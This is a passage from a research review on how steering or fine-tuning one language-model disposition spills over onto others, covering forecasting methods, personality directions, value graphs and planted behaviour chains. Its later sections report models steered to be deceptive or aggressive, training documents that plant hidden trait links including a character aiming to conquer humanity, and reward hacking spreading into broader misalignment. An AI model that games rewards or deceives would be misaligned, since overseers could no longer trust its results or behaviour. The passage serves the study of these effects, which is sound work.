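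The matrix is fairly reliable. When the researchers estimated it twice from separate halves of the prompts, the rank correlations between the two versions were 0.73, 0.84 and 0.86. A second language model agreed closely with the first judge on the answers it rescored (0.93). Human ratings provide much less support. One researcher rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement with the judge reached the team's standard of 0.70 on only four.

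### A few broad patterns, and many exceptions

Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were significant, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. A typical one changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 in a small control. These were among the largest in Gemma-3-4B:

| Steered behaviour | Behaviour that moved | Change in score |
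|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Working towards a solution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy marketing copy | −0.89 |

Some directions had far more side effects than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative moved 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent moved 9. (Such counts are one way to measure centrality, which a later section takes up.)

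Most of the large effects in the table follow one pattern, which accounts for about 64% of the variance in all three language models. Anything that makes answers more elaborate also increases initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and reduces terseness. Most of this pattern seems to come from the steering itself, rather than from the judge rewarding long answers. It remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, and in unsteered answers the largest pattern in the scores accounted for only 9 to 10% of the variance.

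To count how many patterns matter, they used the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance that pattern $k$ accounts for. Five equally strong patterns would give 5, and a single one would give 1. The results were 4.6, 4.8 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled data. These figures come from a version of the matrix in which every affected behaviour has the same variance. In the original version the ratio is about 2.3, because one pattern with 64% of the variance leaves little for the others.

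About half of the significant side effects are due more to the smaller patterns than to the main one. This counts against elaboration as a single latent cause, although the small number of dimensions might suggest one. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% did so with opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B for thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it for disclosure made it less thorough. By the sign test described earlier, such pairs count against both a single factor and a symmetric network.

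Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half 200 times, and both halves reproduced both signs in at least 95% of the splits, so noise doesn't explain these pairs. Several factors still could, which is consistent with the nearly five effective dimensions.

Safety behaviours fit the main pattern in Qwen but not in the two Gemma models. In Qwen, how strictly the model refused requests was closely tied to how much it elaborated. In the Gemma models, the smaller patterns accounted for more of the effects on safety. A developer who knew only that a direction makes answers longer could therefore predict something about refusals in Qwen but little about them in Gemma.

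### Why similar directions are a poor guide

The usual shortcut is to compare the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the directions for thoroughness and disclosure have a cosine similarity of 0.6, one might expect steering toward either trait to increase the other.

The cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't correctly predict spillover for pairs of behaviours where the effect is positive in one direction and negative in the other. Ong and colleagues found that it explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in spillover in the three language models, on behaviours left out of the fitting. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%.

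The underlying problem is that a language model may not recognise a behaviour in its activations along the same direction that produces it. For small pushes, the spillover is approximately

$$S(A \to B) \propto \langle v_A, g_B \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The vector $g_B$ is the direction to which behaviour B is most sensitive. Cosine similarity uses $v_B$ in its place, which would be fine if the two were parallel. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence that they often are not. Its directions for personality traits were useful for detecting a trait, but whether they could change it depended heavily on the context, and explicit instructions about personality overrode them.

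Cosine could still be useful despite its symmetry. A symmetric forecast can get one of the two signs right in each opposite pair, so if 18% to 26% of pairs are opposite, it could still predict 87% to 91% of all signs correctly. The same limit applies to a network's undirected edges.

Ong and colleagues found that steering directions more similar to the refusal direction had no greater effect on refusals in any of the three language models, so similarity did not work as a safety check. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, cite earlier work in which overlap with the refusal direction did predict a loss of safety, although removing the overlap did not reliably restore it. The results may differ partly because Ong and colleagues tested borderline requests rather than deliberate attacks on a language model's safeguards.

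### Following the push through the layers

To do better than cosine, Ong and colleagues estimated how a push changes as it moves through the language model. They needed only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per language model, with activations from two layers: the one where they would steer and another four or five layers later. The forecast has three steps:

- For each behaviour B, fit a probe $r_B$, a list of weights that predicts the judge's score for B from the later layer's activations.
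- Fit a propagation map $W$, a table of numbers that predicts the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's. Both fits are ridge regressions, which keep the weights small so that they don't follow noise in the sample.
- Send the steering direction through the map and read the result with the probe.

The forecast is

$$\hat S(A \to B) = \langle W v_A,\, r_B \rangle.$$

This equals $\langle v_A, W^{\mathsf T} r_B \rangle$, so $W^{\mathsf T} r_B$ serves as an estimate of the sensitive direction $g_B$.

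An invented example with two activations shows how this can produce opposite signs. Let the directions for thoroughness and disclosure be $v_T = (1, 0)$ and $v_D = (0.6, 0.8)$. Between the two layers, the model multiplies the first activation by 0.8 and the second by 1.5. The probes are $r_T = (1, -0.5)$ for thoroughness and $r_D = (0.5, 1)$ for disclosure.

Steering for thoroughness arrives at the later layer as (0.8, 0), and the disclosure probe reads it as 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.40. Steering for disclosure arrives as (0.48, 1.2), which the thoroughness probe reads as 0.48 − 0.60 = −0.12. The three kinds of forecast are then:

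| Forecast | Thoroughness → disclosure | Disclosure → thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Probe without the map | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Probe with the map | +0.40 | −0.12 |

The probe alone makes the forecasts unequal, and in this example the map is needed to get the second sign right.

### How good are the forecasts?

Ong and colleagues tested each method on behaviours whose measured side effects it had not seen. In one test the new behaviour was the one steered, and in the other it was the one affected. They included only the 37 to 46 affected behaviours that the probes could recognise reasonably well. The table gives the range of average rank correlations across the three language models:

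| Forecast | New steered behaviour | New affected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the written definitions | 0.07–0.10 | not tested |
| Cosine similarity | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Cosine, adjusted for shared variation | 0.24–0.27 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Probe without the map | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Average effect on each behaviour | 0.15–0.26 | 0.13–0.26 |
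| Copying the most similar measured behaviour | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |

The propagation map predicted side effects better than plain cosine in all six comparisons, though one of the differences was not significant. The correlations are still modest compared with the maximum of about 0.8 to 0.9 that is possible given measurement noise. When all 67 behaviours are included, they fall to between 0.16 and 0.30, and in Gemma-3-4B the average effect on each behaviour predicts the effects of a new direction better than the map does.

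Copying works best, but it requires an already measured matrix. For a new direction, the method finds the most similar direction in the matrix and copies its side effects. This also uses cosine similarity, but much more successfully. If $v_A$ and $v_C$ are nearly the same, then $\langle v_A, g_B\rangle$ and $\langle v_C, g_B\rangle$ are nearly the same for every behaviour B, whatever $g_B$ is. Similar directions therefore tend to have similar side effects on other behaviours, even when similarity poorly predicts their effects on each other.

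Ong and colleagues tested how well the map forecasts the direction of change, using the strongest tenth of its predictions. The map got 68%, 78% and 71% of the signs right, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine got 66%, 75% and 67% right on its own strongest predictions, and the difference between the two methods was within the noise. The map's firmer advantage is that it can make forecasts for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

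Among the large effects that the map flagged, it predicted the sign correctly at least 90% of the time. But it flagged only about a fifth of all large effects, so a developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first but would still need to test the effects it didn't flag.

The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which is steered. The affected behaviour accounted for 34% to 49% of the variance in size, and the steered behaviour accounted for 5% to 15%. A list of the behaviours that usually change a lot was better than the propagation map for finding the largest side effects of a new steering direction.

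The average effect of steering on each behaviour corresponds to drift in fine-tuning. Drift forecast signed spillover fairly well, but the average steering effect predicts the size of the effects and is much worse at ranking them by signed value. This is presumably in part because a shift common to positive and negative steering cancels out of the slopes.

The effect of steering also depends on how much a behaviour can still change. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes 53 directions for character traits in two language models. In one model, steering raised hyperbole and impoliteness by about 40 points on average, while steering for respectfulness slightly lowered it. The unsteered model was already respectful, so there was little room for an increase.

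Most of the forecasting error seems to come from the probes. Replacing the map's prediction with the true change in activations after steering barely helped in two of the three language models. Refitting the probes on steered answers raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70, but this requires running the experiment the forecast was meant to replace. A probe fitted on ordinary answers learns what usually accompanies a behaviour, and steering can break those associations.

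The same difficulty could affect any network estimated from observational data. Ong and colleagues checked whether spillover was strongest between behaviours with similar scores across ordinary answers. In a smaller matrix with 26 steered behaviours, this similarity explained none of the variance in spillover. Cosine explained almost none of it either, so that matrix may have been unusually hard to predict. They also tested overall similarity rather than partial correlations, which might do better. Still, the result is discouraging for predicting spillover from ordinary behaviour.

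### The same target, different side effects

Ong and colleagues built all their directions in one way. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five methods of steering in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tried to change refusals, reduce bias and reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements), then measured the effects on 18 datasets. Their measure of spillover, which they call entanglement, is the typical size of the change on the $n$ datasets that the intervention did not target:

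$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}.$$

Squaring removes the signs, so improvements count as much as losses. Noise also counts as entanglement, but it can't have contributed much, because reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed the most, along with moral and political judgements.

Entanglement depended on the combination of method, language model and target. For example, steering against statements that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A developer who had measured this edge in one of these models would have predicted the wrong sign for the other.

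The sign of a side effect can also depend on how the researcher computed the direction. Siu and colleagues used two methods to make Llama produce fewer unsupported claims. Adding the direction along which activations varied most also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while adding a difference of means from multiple-choice prompts increased them. A network would need edges with opposite signs to describe these two interventions, even though they have the same name and target the same disposition.

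This is hard to reconcile with a single, general network of a language model's dispositions. A network might still be useful for one language model and one method of steering. Some broad patterns also seem to recur across language models. Ong and colleagues found the elaboration pattern in all three of their models, and Siu and colleagues found that social behaviours were the most sensitive to changes in refusal at every size of Qwen they tested.

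Siu and colleagues could reduce the side effects without knowing their pattern. Their standard procedure discarded any setting that changed the language model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering often worked better, but entanglement could more than double. Steering only on prompts that resembled the intended kind usually kept most of the benefit with less entanglement. This approach worked poorly for bias, because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary instructions.

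They hypothesize that a language model stores more concepts than it has separate activations for, so concepts share activations and steering one concept disturbs others. Their experiments don't test this.

### Personality directions at right angles

Personality traits are a natural test of whether a developer can prevent spillover by choosing better directions. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) concluded in *PERSONA* that trait directions are nearly independent and that one can add and subtract them like ordinary quantities. A direction for nervousness raised nervousness by 83.8 points out of 100 and carelessness by only 15.4. When they added a direction for inventiveness, the two directions' effects on carelessness added up.

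In another test, Feng and colleagues kept a language model outgoing while varying its compassion. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, but extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. Extraversion was already high, which may have hidden some spillover. They also tested only a few pairs this way.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after measuring every pair of the Big Five personality traits. They used Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers from 1 to 5. They also made the five directions orthogonal (at right angles to each other), which should have removed the spillover if overlap between directions caused it.

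It did not. In Llama, switching a fully orthogonal direction from down to up changed its own trait by 2.9 to 3.7 points, but the other traits moved too. This is the spillover for each pair, measured in the same way:

| Pair of traits | Steering the first moved the second by | Steering the second moved the first by |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and conscientiousness | 1.90 | 1.44 |
| Openness and extraversion | 3.00 | 1.88 |
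| Openness and agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.89 |
| Openness and neuroticism | −3.00 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | −1.11 | −0.38 |
| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | 2.56 | 2.78 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | −2.00 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| Extraversion and neuroticism | −2.50 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | −3.11 | −3.13 |

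Steering openness changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than openness itself, which moved by 2.90. On average, the spillover was about 70% as large as the change in the steered trait. Orthogonal directions also seemed to make the answers less fluent.

Every pair in this table has matching signs, so the table passes the sign test, unlike the matrix of Ong and colleagues. A single factor such as social desirability could explain all the signs except the negative link between conscientiousness and extraversion, which was positive in Ministral. The judge may contribute to that factor, because it might score an anxious answer as less agreeable whatever the answer contains. The numbers are also rough, since they are all multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth, and each seems to be an average over only eight to ten questions.

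Making $v_A$ orthogonal to $v_B$ doesn't help because it sets $\langle v_A, v_B\rangle$ to zero, while spillover depends on $\langle v_A, g_B\rangle$. In the invented example, making the disclosure direction orthogonal to the thoroughness direction changes it from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). It then arrives at the later layer as (0, 1.5), and its forecast effect on thoroughness goes from −0.12 to −0.75 because the original overlap had been cancelling part of the harm.

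Feng and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Their directions for nervousness and carelessness had a cosine of 0.60 but little spillover, while Bhandari and colleagues found large spillover at a cosine of zero. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different language models and scoring, but neither result suggests that the angle between two directions is a good measure of how much the traits interfere.

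Orthogonal directions are nonetheless a popular remedy. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) attribute failures to steer several traits at once to interference between the directions, and they make the directions orthogonal one after another. Bhandari and colleagues tried a simple version of this step-by-step approach, in which the result depends on the order of the traits. In Llama, it reversed the effect of steering for two traits. Steering towards conscientiousness, for example, lowered it by 3 points.

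A more promising approach is to limit the disturbance directly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for activations that express the desired behaviour strongly enough while changing other commonly used directions as little as possible. This protects performance in general. To protect one behaviour B, a developer would want a direction orthogonal to $g_B$ instead of $v_B$. In the invented example, the direction (0.68, 0.73) has almost no forecast effect on thoroughness and keeps about 95% of the effect on disclosure. Finding such a direction in a real language model requires a good estimate of $g_B$, so the developer needs an accurate probe for every behaviour they want to protect.

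## Does a change travel from one disposition to the next?

Changes reach dispositions that nobody targeted, even ones with no direct link to the target, but no experiment has yet shown that they spread through the dispositions in between. The route matters to developers. If warmth raises risk-taking only through sycophancy, a developer could train for warmth without raising risk-taking by holding sycophancy down. That would not work if all three depend on the character the language model is playing, because risk-taking could still rise with warmth.

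A spillover matrix alone can't settle whether a change travels from one disposition to the next, because it shows that changing disposition A also changed disposition C, but not how. Researchers have tried inferring the direction of the links between dispositions from a language model's answers, steering one feature and tracking the others over time, and using training documents to create links.

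### Inferring arrows from answers

*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* is an attempt to determine the direction of influence among 17 values, including achievement, empathy, resilience and social cynicism. Two small language models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, answered a questionnaire with items such as "Should I hang around doing nothing?" Each answer scored +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it favoured the value being measured.

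They varied the language model's answers with role prompts and feature steering. A role prompt gave the model a name, gender, job and personality type. Feature steering amplified one of 25 internal features a hundredfold. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable parts. Combining 100 roles and one empty role with each of the 25 features produced 101 × 25 = 2,525 answer profiles.

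The researchers then ran the Peter-Clark algorithm, one of the oldest methods of causal discovery, which means inferring causal arrows from data. Undirected networks are not much good for this purpose. Park, Waldorp and Ryan (2024), in *Discovering cyclic causal models in psychological research*, note that they tend to perform poorly at recovering causal structures without loops. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, describe the algorithm's four steps:

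1. Join every pair of variables with a line.
2. Delete the line between two variables if they are independent, either outright or when some set of the other variables is held constant.
3. Find every case where A and C are both joined to B but not to each other. If A and C became independent without B being held constant, draw arrows from both of them into B.
4. Add any further arrows that are needed to avoid creating new places where two such arrows meet.

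In the earlier example of warmth, sycophancy and risk-taking, the algorithm would delete the line between warmth and risk-taking but leave the other two lines without arrows, because all three causal arrangements fit the data. If warmth and risk-taking had been uncorrelated from the start, it would draw arrows from both to sycophancy.

To decide whether two values were independent, the researchers used Fisher's test:

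$$z = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{N-k-3}\;\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the partial correlation with $k$ other values held constant, and $N$ is the number of profiles. At the 5% level, the algorithm keeps a line if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 2,525 profiles, a partial correlation of 0.04 is enough to keep a line. The test assumes that the profiles are independent, but each role appears in 25 of them, so the algorithm probably kept some lines that it should have deleted.

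It also makes the strong assumptions that causes form no loops, that no effects happen to cancel out and make related variables look independent, and that there are no hidden common causes. The last assumption is hard to accept here, because a role prompt is supposed to change many values at once, presumably through the language model's representation of the character.

Nothing in the algorithm's output would show that this assumption was wrong. As shown earlier, a single latent factor leaves a partial correlation between every pair of dispositions, so with enough data the algorithm would keep every line between them. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) describes a variant, Fast Causal Inference, that allows any number of hidden variables. That variant would have been safer for this data.

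### What the arrows predicted

The researchers tested their graph on 25 new roles and on questions they had held back. When a value differed from its baseline, they counted how many of the values downstream of it had also changed and how many of the other values had. They did the same with a graph that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory of human values, a standard account in psychology of which values support or oppose each other.

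| Language model and method | Estimated graph: downstream values | Estimated graph: other values | GPT-4o's graph: downstream values | GPT-4o's graph: other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, role prompts | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2B, feature steering | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama3-8B, role prompts | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama3-8B, feature steering | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

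With the estimated graph, downstream values changed more often in all four rows, by 13, 6, 10 and 28 percentage points. Only the last difference is large. Even in that row, the values expected to stay the same changed 46% of the time, so a developer would still need to test them.

GPT-4o's graph is a weak baseline. The values it placed downstream changed *less* often than the others in every row, so it did worse than we would expect from a graph with random arrows. A better baseline would be how often each value changes in general, the counterpart of drift in fine-tuning, because a graph whose arrows happened to lead to changeable values would score well even if it contained no information about which value affects which.

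The measure also ignores the direction of change. If the graph linked empathy to resilience, either a fall or a rise in resilience would count as a success. Each score is an average over a limited number of questions, so one different answer can count as a change.

A more basic problem is that the researchers never changed one value by itself. They changed a role or a feature, and then treated every value that had moved as if they had steered it. Role prompts moved 14.6 of the 17 values on average in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while feature steering moved 4.3 and 4.2. (The figure of 14.6 is hard to reconcile with the table. It implies that values changed about 85% of the time, so the researchers may have counted differently.)

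The frequencies therefore show which values change together, and they are much the same in both directions. Suppose warmth and sycophancy each change in 60 of 100 settings, and both change in 45. Each then changes in 75% of the settings where the other does, so an arrow from warmth to sycophancy would do as well on this test as an arrow from sycophancy to warmth.

So the graph captures a pattern that holds for new roles and questions, but the test doesn't show that changing one disposition changes those its arrows point to. The pattern may also be specific to these two language models. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (2026) compared eight language models and found that large models from different families had more similar correlations between values than small models from the same family did.

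### Symptoms that keep each other going

Lee and colleagues did target one feature at a time. They chose twelve features that correspond to symptoms of depression or mania, in six opposed pairs:

| Depression | Mania |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Manic mood |
| Low self-esteem | Grandiosity |
| Negativity bias | Positivity bias |
| Guilt | Lack of remorse |
| Risk-aversion | Risk-seeking |
| Self-harm | Hostility |

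The study covered twelve language models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. Detectors trained for each model measured how strongly a sentence activated each feature, and they also supplied the steering directions.

At each of 50 steps, the language model answered 30 questions about topics such as its mood, self-view and attitude to risk. During the first 25 steps, Lee and colleagues steered the answers to the four questions most closely related to the chosen feature. They then let the model continue without steering.

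In Qwen3-32B, the language model reported in most detail, other features rose during the steering, and many stayed high for the remaining 25 steps. The depressive features rose together, as did the manic ones, but effects between the two groups were weaker. An algorithm related to the Peter-Clark algorithm, designed for time series and able to represent loops over time, found many positive links within each group. Links between the groups were sparser and mostly weak or negative.

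The features also affected decisions. In a simulated counselling session and a game about collecting coconuts, steering towards negativity bias made the language model less cooperative and more aggressive, deceptive and avoidant.

This is much better causal evidence than the value graph provides, because Lee and colleagues chose which feature to raise and each answer could depend only on answers from the previous step. Steering guilt changed other features, but it is less clear that guilt acted on them one by one, as in the network theory of mental disorders.

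### The loop in the task

The feedback came from the task, which showed the language model its previous answers to the other 29 questions. Lee and colleagues left out its previous answer to the question being asked so that it couldn't repeat it, but it could still pick up the tone of the others. Their instructions probably encouraged this by describing the language model as capable of subjective experience and asking it to report that experience.

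A simple calculation shows how far tone alone could go. Suppose there are no links between particular symptoms, and each answer is just $c$ times as depressed as the average of the other 29. If steering holds four answers at a level of 1, the other 26 settle where

$$x = \frac{c\,(4 + 25x)}{29}, \qquad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{4c}{29 - 25c}.$$

With $c = 0.95$, the other answers reach 0.72. Once steering stops, the average falls by 5% a step, to about 0.21 after 25 steps. With $c = 0.99$, the other answers reach 0.93, and the average is still 0.73 after the same 25 steps. A language model that matches the tone of its context well would therefore show both spread and persistence, even without a network of symptoms.

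Explaining the two groups requires one more assumption, a single scale of mood that runs from depression to mania. If the depressive features load positively on it and the manic ones negatively, features correlate positively within each group and negatively between them, which is largely what Lee and colleagues found. They had also picked the features in opposed pairs, so the grouping is not very surprising. The detectors may have strengthened it, because a sentence in their training data could be labelled with several symptoms.

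Feeding a language model's output back to it can produce stable states in tasks unrelated to mental disorders. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models pass texts along a chain, each one rewriting what it received. Some properties of the texts drifted towards fixed levels, and this tendency was stronger for toxicity than for length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in arithmetic. Language models kept a running sum over many turns, and the researchers replaced some of the earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors a language model's history contained, the more errors it made. The language model seems to continue as the sort of system that gets sums wrong, and the result is no reason to think that arithmetic errors form a causal network.

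This also suggests another explanation for a result from Lee and colleagues, who found that features spread and persisted more in larger language models, and that the estimated links became denser. They take this as a sign that the structure of mental disorder emerges with size. But larger language models are generally better at continuing whatever text they're given, which would mean a higher $c$ in the calculation above. Sinha and colleagues found that greater size did not reduce the influence of earlier errors, even in language models with more than 200 billion parameters.

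Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected by the errors. If reasoning also stopped the depressive answers from persisting, that would suggest the models were imitating the context, though a defender of the network model could reply that reasoning works like therapy.

### Resistance to correction

Another result from Lee and colleagues is harder to explain by tone-matching. They showed the language models a history of 29 answers, followed by an instruction to respond normally. The history expressed either many symptoms or a single symptom, at the same overall strength. Qwen3-32B mostly returned to normal after the single-symptom history but often failed to after the many-symptom one.

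They argue that if a language model were only keeping its text coherent, it would do the opposite, because a history about one symptom is more coherent. Most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters did this. Larger models followed the corrective instructions better overall, but the gap between the two kinds of history widened in the direction the network theory predicts.

A common cause could also explain this result. Someone who reports low mood, guilt and low self-esteem is more recognisably depressed than someone who gives 29 answers about guilt. The mixed history is therefore stronger evidence about what kind of character is speaking, so a language model that infers a character from its context should be less likely to drop that character.

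The histories also came from only three of the larger language models, and all twelve models read the same ones. Most of them were therefore "resisting" correction because of text that another model had written. Something in the text kept the symptoms going, and this didn't depend on a state the model had developed earlier.

Lee and colleagues set aside the persona explanation as too vague to test, but it makes a fairly clear prediction here. If one mood lies behind all the symptoms, raising any of them should change the others in the same proportions. To test this, a researcher could insert one guilty answer into an otherwise neutral history, measure every feature one step later, and repeat this for each symptom. The patterns of effects should differ only in size if the symptoms share a mood, whereas guilt and risk-aversion should each have their own pattern if the symptoms form a network.

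### Planting a chain with documents

*Behavioral Couplings* built a chain on purpose. It invented three characters and generated 1,000 documents about each, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. One character loves owls and acacia trees. Another studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. The third, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and talks people out of their friendships.

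They trained language models on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's behaviours, A, and measured the other, B. After both steps, B appeared in 23% to 93% of responses from Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, depending on the character. It never appeared after either step alone.

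The effect was quite selective. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on the behaviour from the documents, B appeared in 49% to 93% of responses. When they instead trained it to prefer cats or eagles to owls, or to explain science like Mickey Mouse rather than a rubber duck, B appeared in at most 10%, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. The selectivity is less impressive for the owl character, because the researchers had asked for documents saying that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. But they gave no such rule for the other two characters, and the effect was selective there as well.

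To make a chain, they added another 1,000 documents per character that paired B with a new behaviour, C. These documents didn't name the original characters. An automated check of all 8,098 documents found none that described A and C together. Training Qwen3.5-9B on A then produced C as well:

| A (trained) | B (shared by both sets of documents) | C | Responses showing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | Naming Gumi, in South Korea, as its favourite city | 100% |
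| Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | Wanting a giant structure built around the star Polaris | 71% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | Recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates | 64% |

C never appeared after training on the documents alone, or on A without the documents. But the reported controls don't seem to include a language model trained on only the documents that pair B with C, and then on A. That model might still show C, because learning to have a favourite animal may lead it to have favourites in general, and Gumi would be an obvious choice after hundreds of documents about it. If it did show C, the change would not need to travel through B.

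The links did not always work in both directions. Training on B brought out A in 100% of responses for the owl character and 97% for the would-be conqueror, but 0% for Ducky, so an undirected edge would have predicted the wrong result for Ducky. The researchers suggest that Ducky's training examples discouraged friendship in ordinary prose, which may have taught the language model *not* to sound like a duck.

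B also appeared without any training on A. System prompts that asked for A produced B in about half of responses, but the rate varied with the wording. Three similar prompts for the conqueror gave 58%, 62% and 21%. Steering towards A produced B in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of responses for the three characters. Those figures are probably too high, because they are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, with only ten responses each.

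The researchers then made the steering direction for A orthogonal to the direction for B. B still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of responses. Making directions orthogonal did not remove spillover in the experiments on personality traits either.

Finally, they trained the language model to avoid B before training it on A, using 1,000 examples of B and a method that makes such answers less likely. A still reached at least 98% for every character, and B stayed at 0%. So training can prevent a known side effect, at least for behaviours this narrow. But they tried this only with pairs. They never suppressed B in the chain and measured C, which is the most important test here.

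### A chain or a character?

The obvious explanation for the results in the table is that the change passed from A to B and then from B to C. The other explanation is that the documents taught the language model about a kind of character who does A, B and C, and training on A made the model play that character. This second explanation applies the persona selection model to an invented persona.

The way the researchers measured C is evidence against the simplest version of the chain. They asked about the favourite city in a separate conversation, with no question about trees, so the language model had not said anything about acacias when it named Gumi. In the network theory of mental disorders, insomnia causes fatigue because the person has slept badly, but here B did not have to happen for C to appear. Any chain must run through an inclination towards B inside the language model, and it's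 not obvious how that would differ from playing a character who is inclined towards B.

The documents also explained some of the links. The conqueror wants the structure around Polaris because it will help in ruling humanity, and the whisky is meant to cause trouble between friends. A language model that learned the character's aim could infer both behaviours from it.

On the other hand, no document described a character with both A and C. The language model had to combine two sets of documents that had only B in common, so B must have mattered during training, unless the missing control shows otherwise. But once the model has linked A to C, B may no longer matter when the model answers a question about cities.

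Research on emergent misalignment gives the persona reading some support. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation that became stronger in misaligned language models. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model back to nearly normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

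Blocking the common source also seems to work. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes removing a persona-related part of the language model's internal space throughout training. The misalignment did not return in a second pass over the data, by which point a milder penalty in earlier work had failed. But these results concern broad misalignment, and a preference for Gumi might spread differently.

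Another experiment looks more like cutting an edge. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which learning to reward hack (get a high score without doing the task properly) made a language model misaligned in other ways. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. But the persona reading explains this result equally well, because without that association, reward hacking is no longer evidence that the Assistant is a bad character.

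### Blocking the middle

The two readings make different predictions about what happens to C when B is blocked. In a linear model, the total effect of A on C is

$$S(A \to C) = d + ab,$$

where $a$ is the effect of A on B, $b$ is the effect of B on C, and $d$ is everything that reaches C by another route. In a pure chain $d$ is zero, so holding B fixed should leave C unchanged. If A and C are connected only through a shared character, $b$ is zero and blocking B should make no difference to C.

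Raising B and finding that C rises would not show that A affects C through B. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) gives an example, using a direction that represents good and bad outcomes inside a language model. Adding the direction changed 3.8% of the model's actions, while each of eight control directions changed at most 1%. But removing it hardly reduced the effect of announcing good or bad news, which fell from 0.313 to 0.303 on the researchers' scale. The direction could influence actions, but the news mostly affected them in some other way.

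The experiment would therefore start with a language model trained on both sets of documents, suppress B as before, train on A and measure C. If C still appeared in about 71% of the conqueror's responses, that would be strong evidence against the chain. A fall to zero would be harder to interpret, because training the model not to talk about conquering humanity might make it abandon the whole character, including the plans for Polaris.

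A fourth behaviour, D, would help with this. The first set of documents could give the character A, B and D, while the second set still paired only B with C. The researchers could then suppress either B or D before training on A:

| Suppressed before training on A | If the change runs through B | If A brings out a shared character |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C appears | C appears |
| B | C stays near zero | C appears, or falls because the whole character is weaker |
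| D | C appears | About the same result as after suppressing B |

Comparing the last two rows distinguishes between the readings. B and D would need to be about equally prominent in the documents and suppressed equally strongly. The researchers should also check that B is really gone by testing the language model with new questions and examining its activations, since an inclination that no longer shows in the model's answers might still affect C.

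A mixed result is quite possible. If suppressing D reduced C from 71% to 50%, and suppressing B reduced C to 20%, both routes would seem to matter, and one of the hybrid models that combine factors with edges would describe the result better than either reading alone.

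## Do changes to central dispositions spread furthest?

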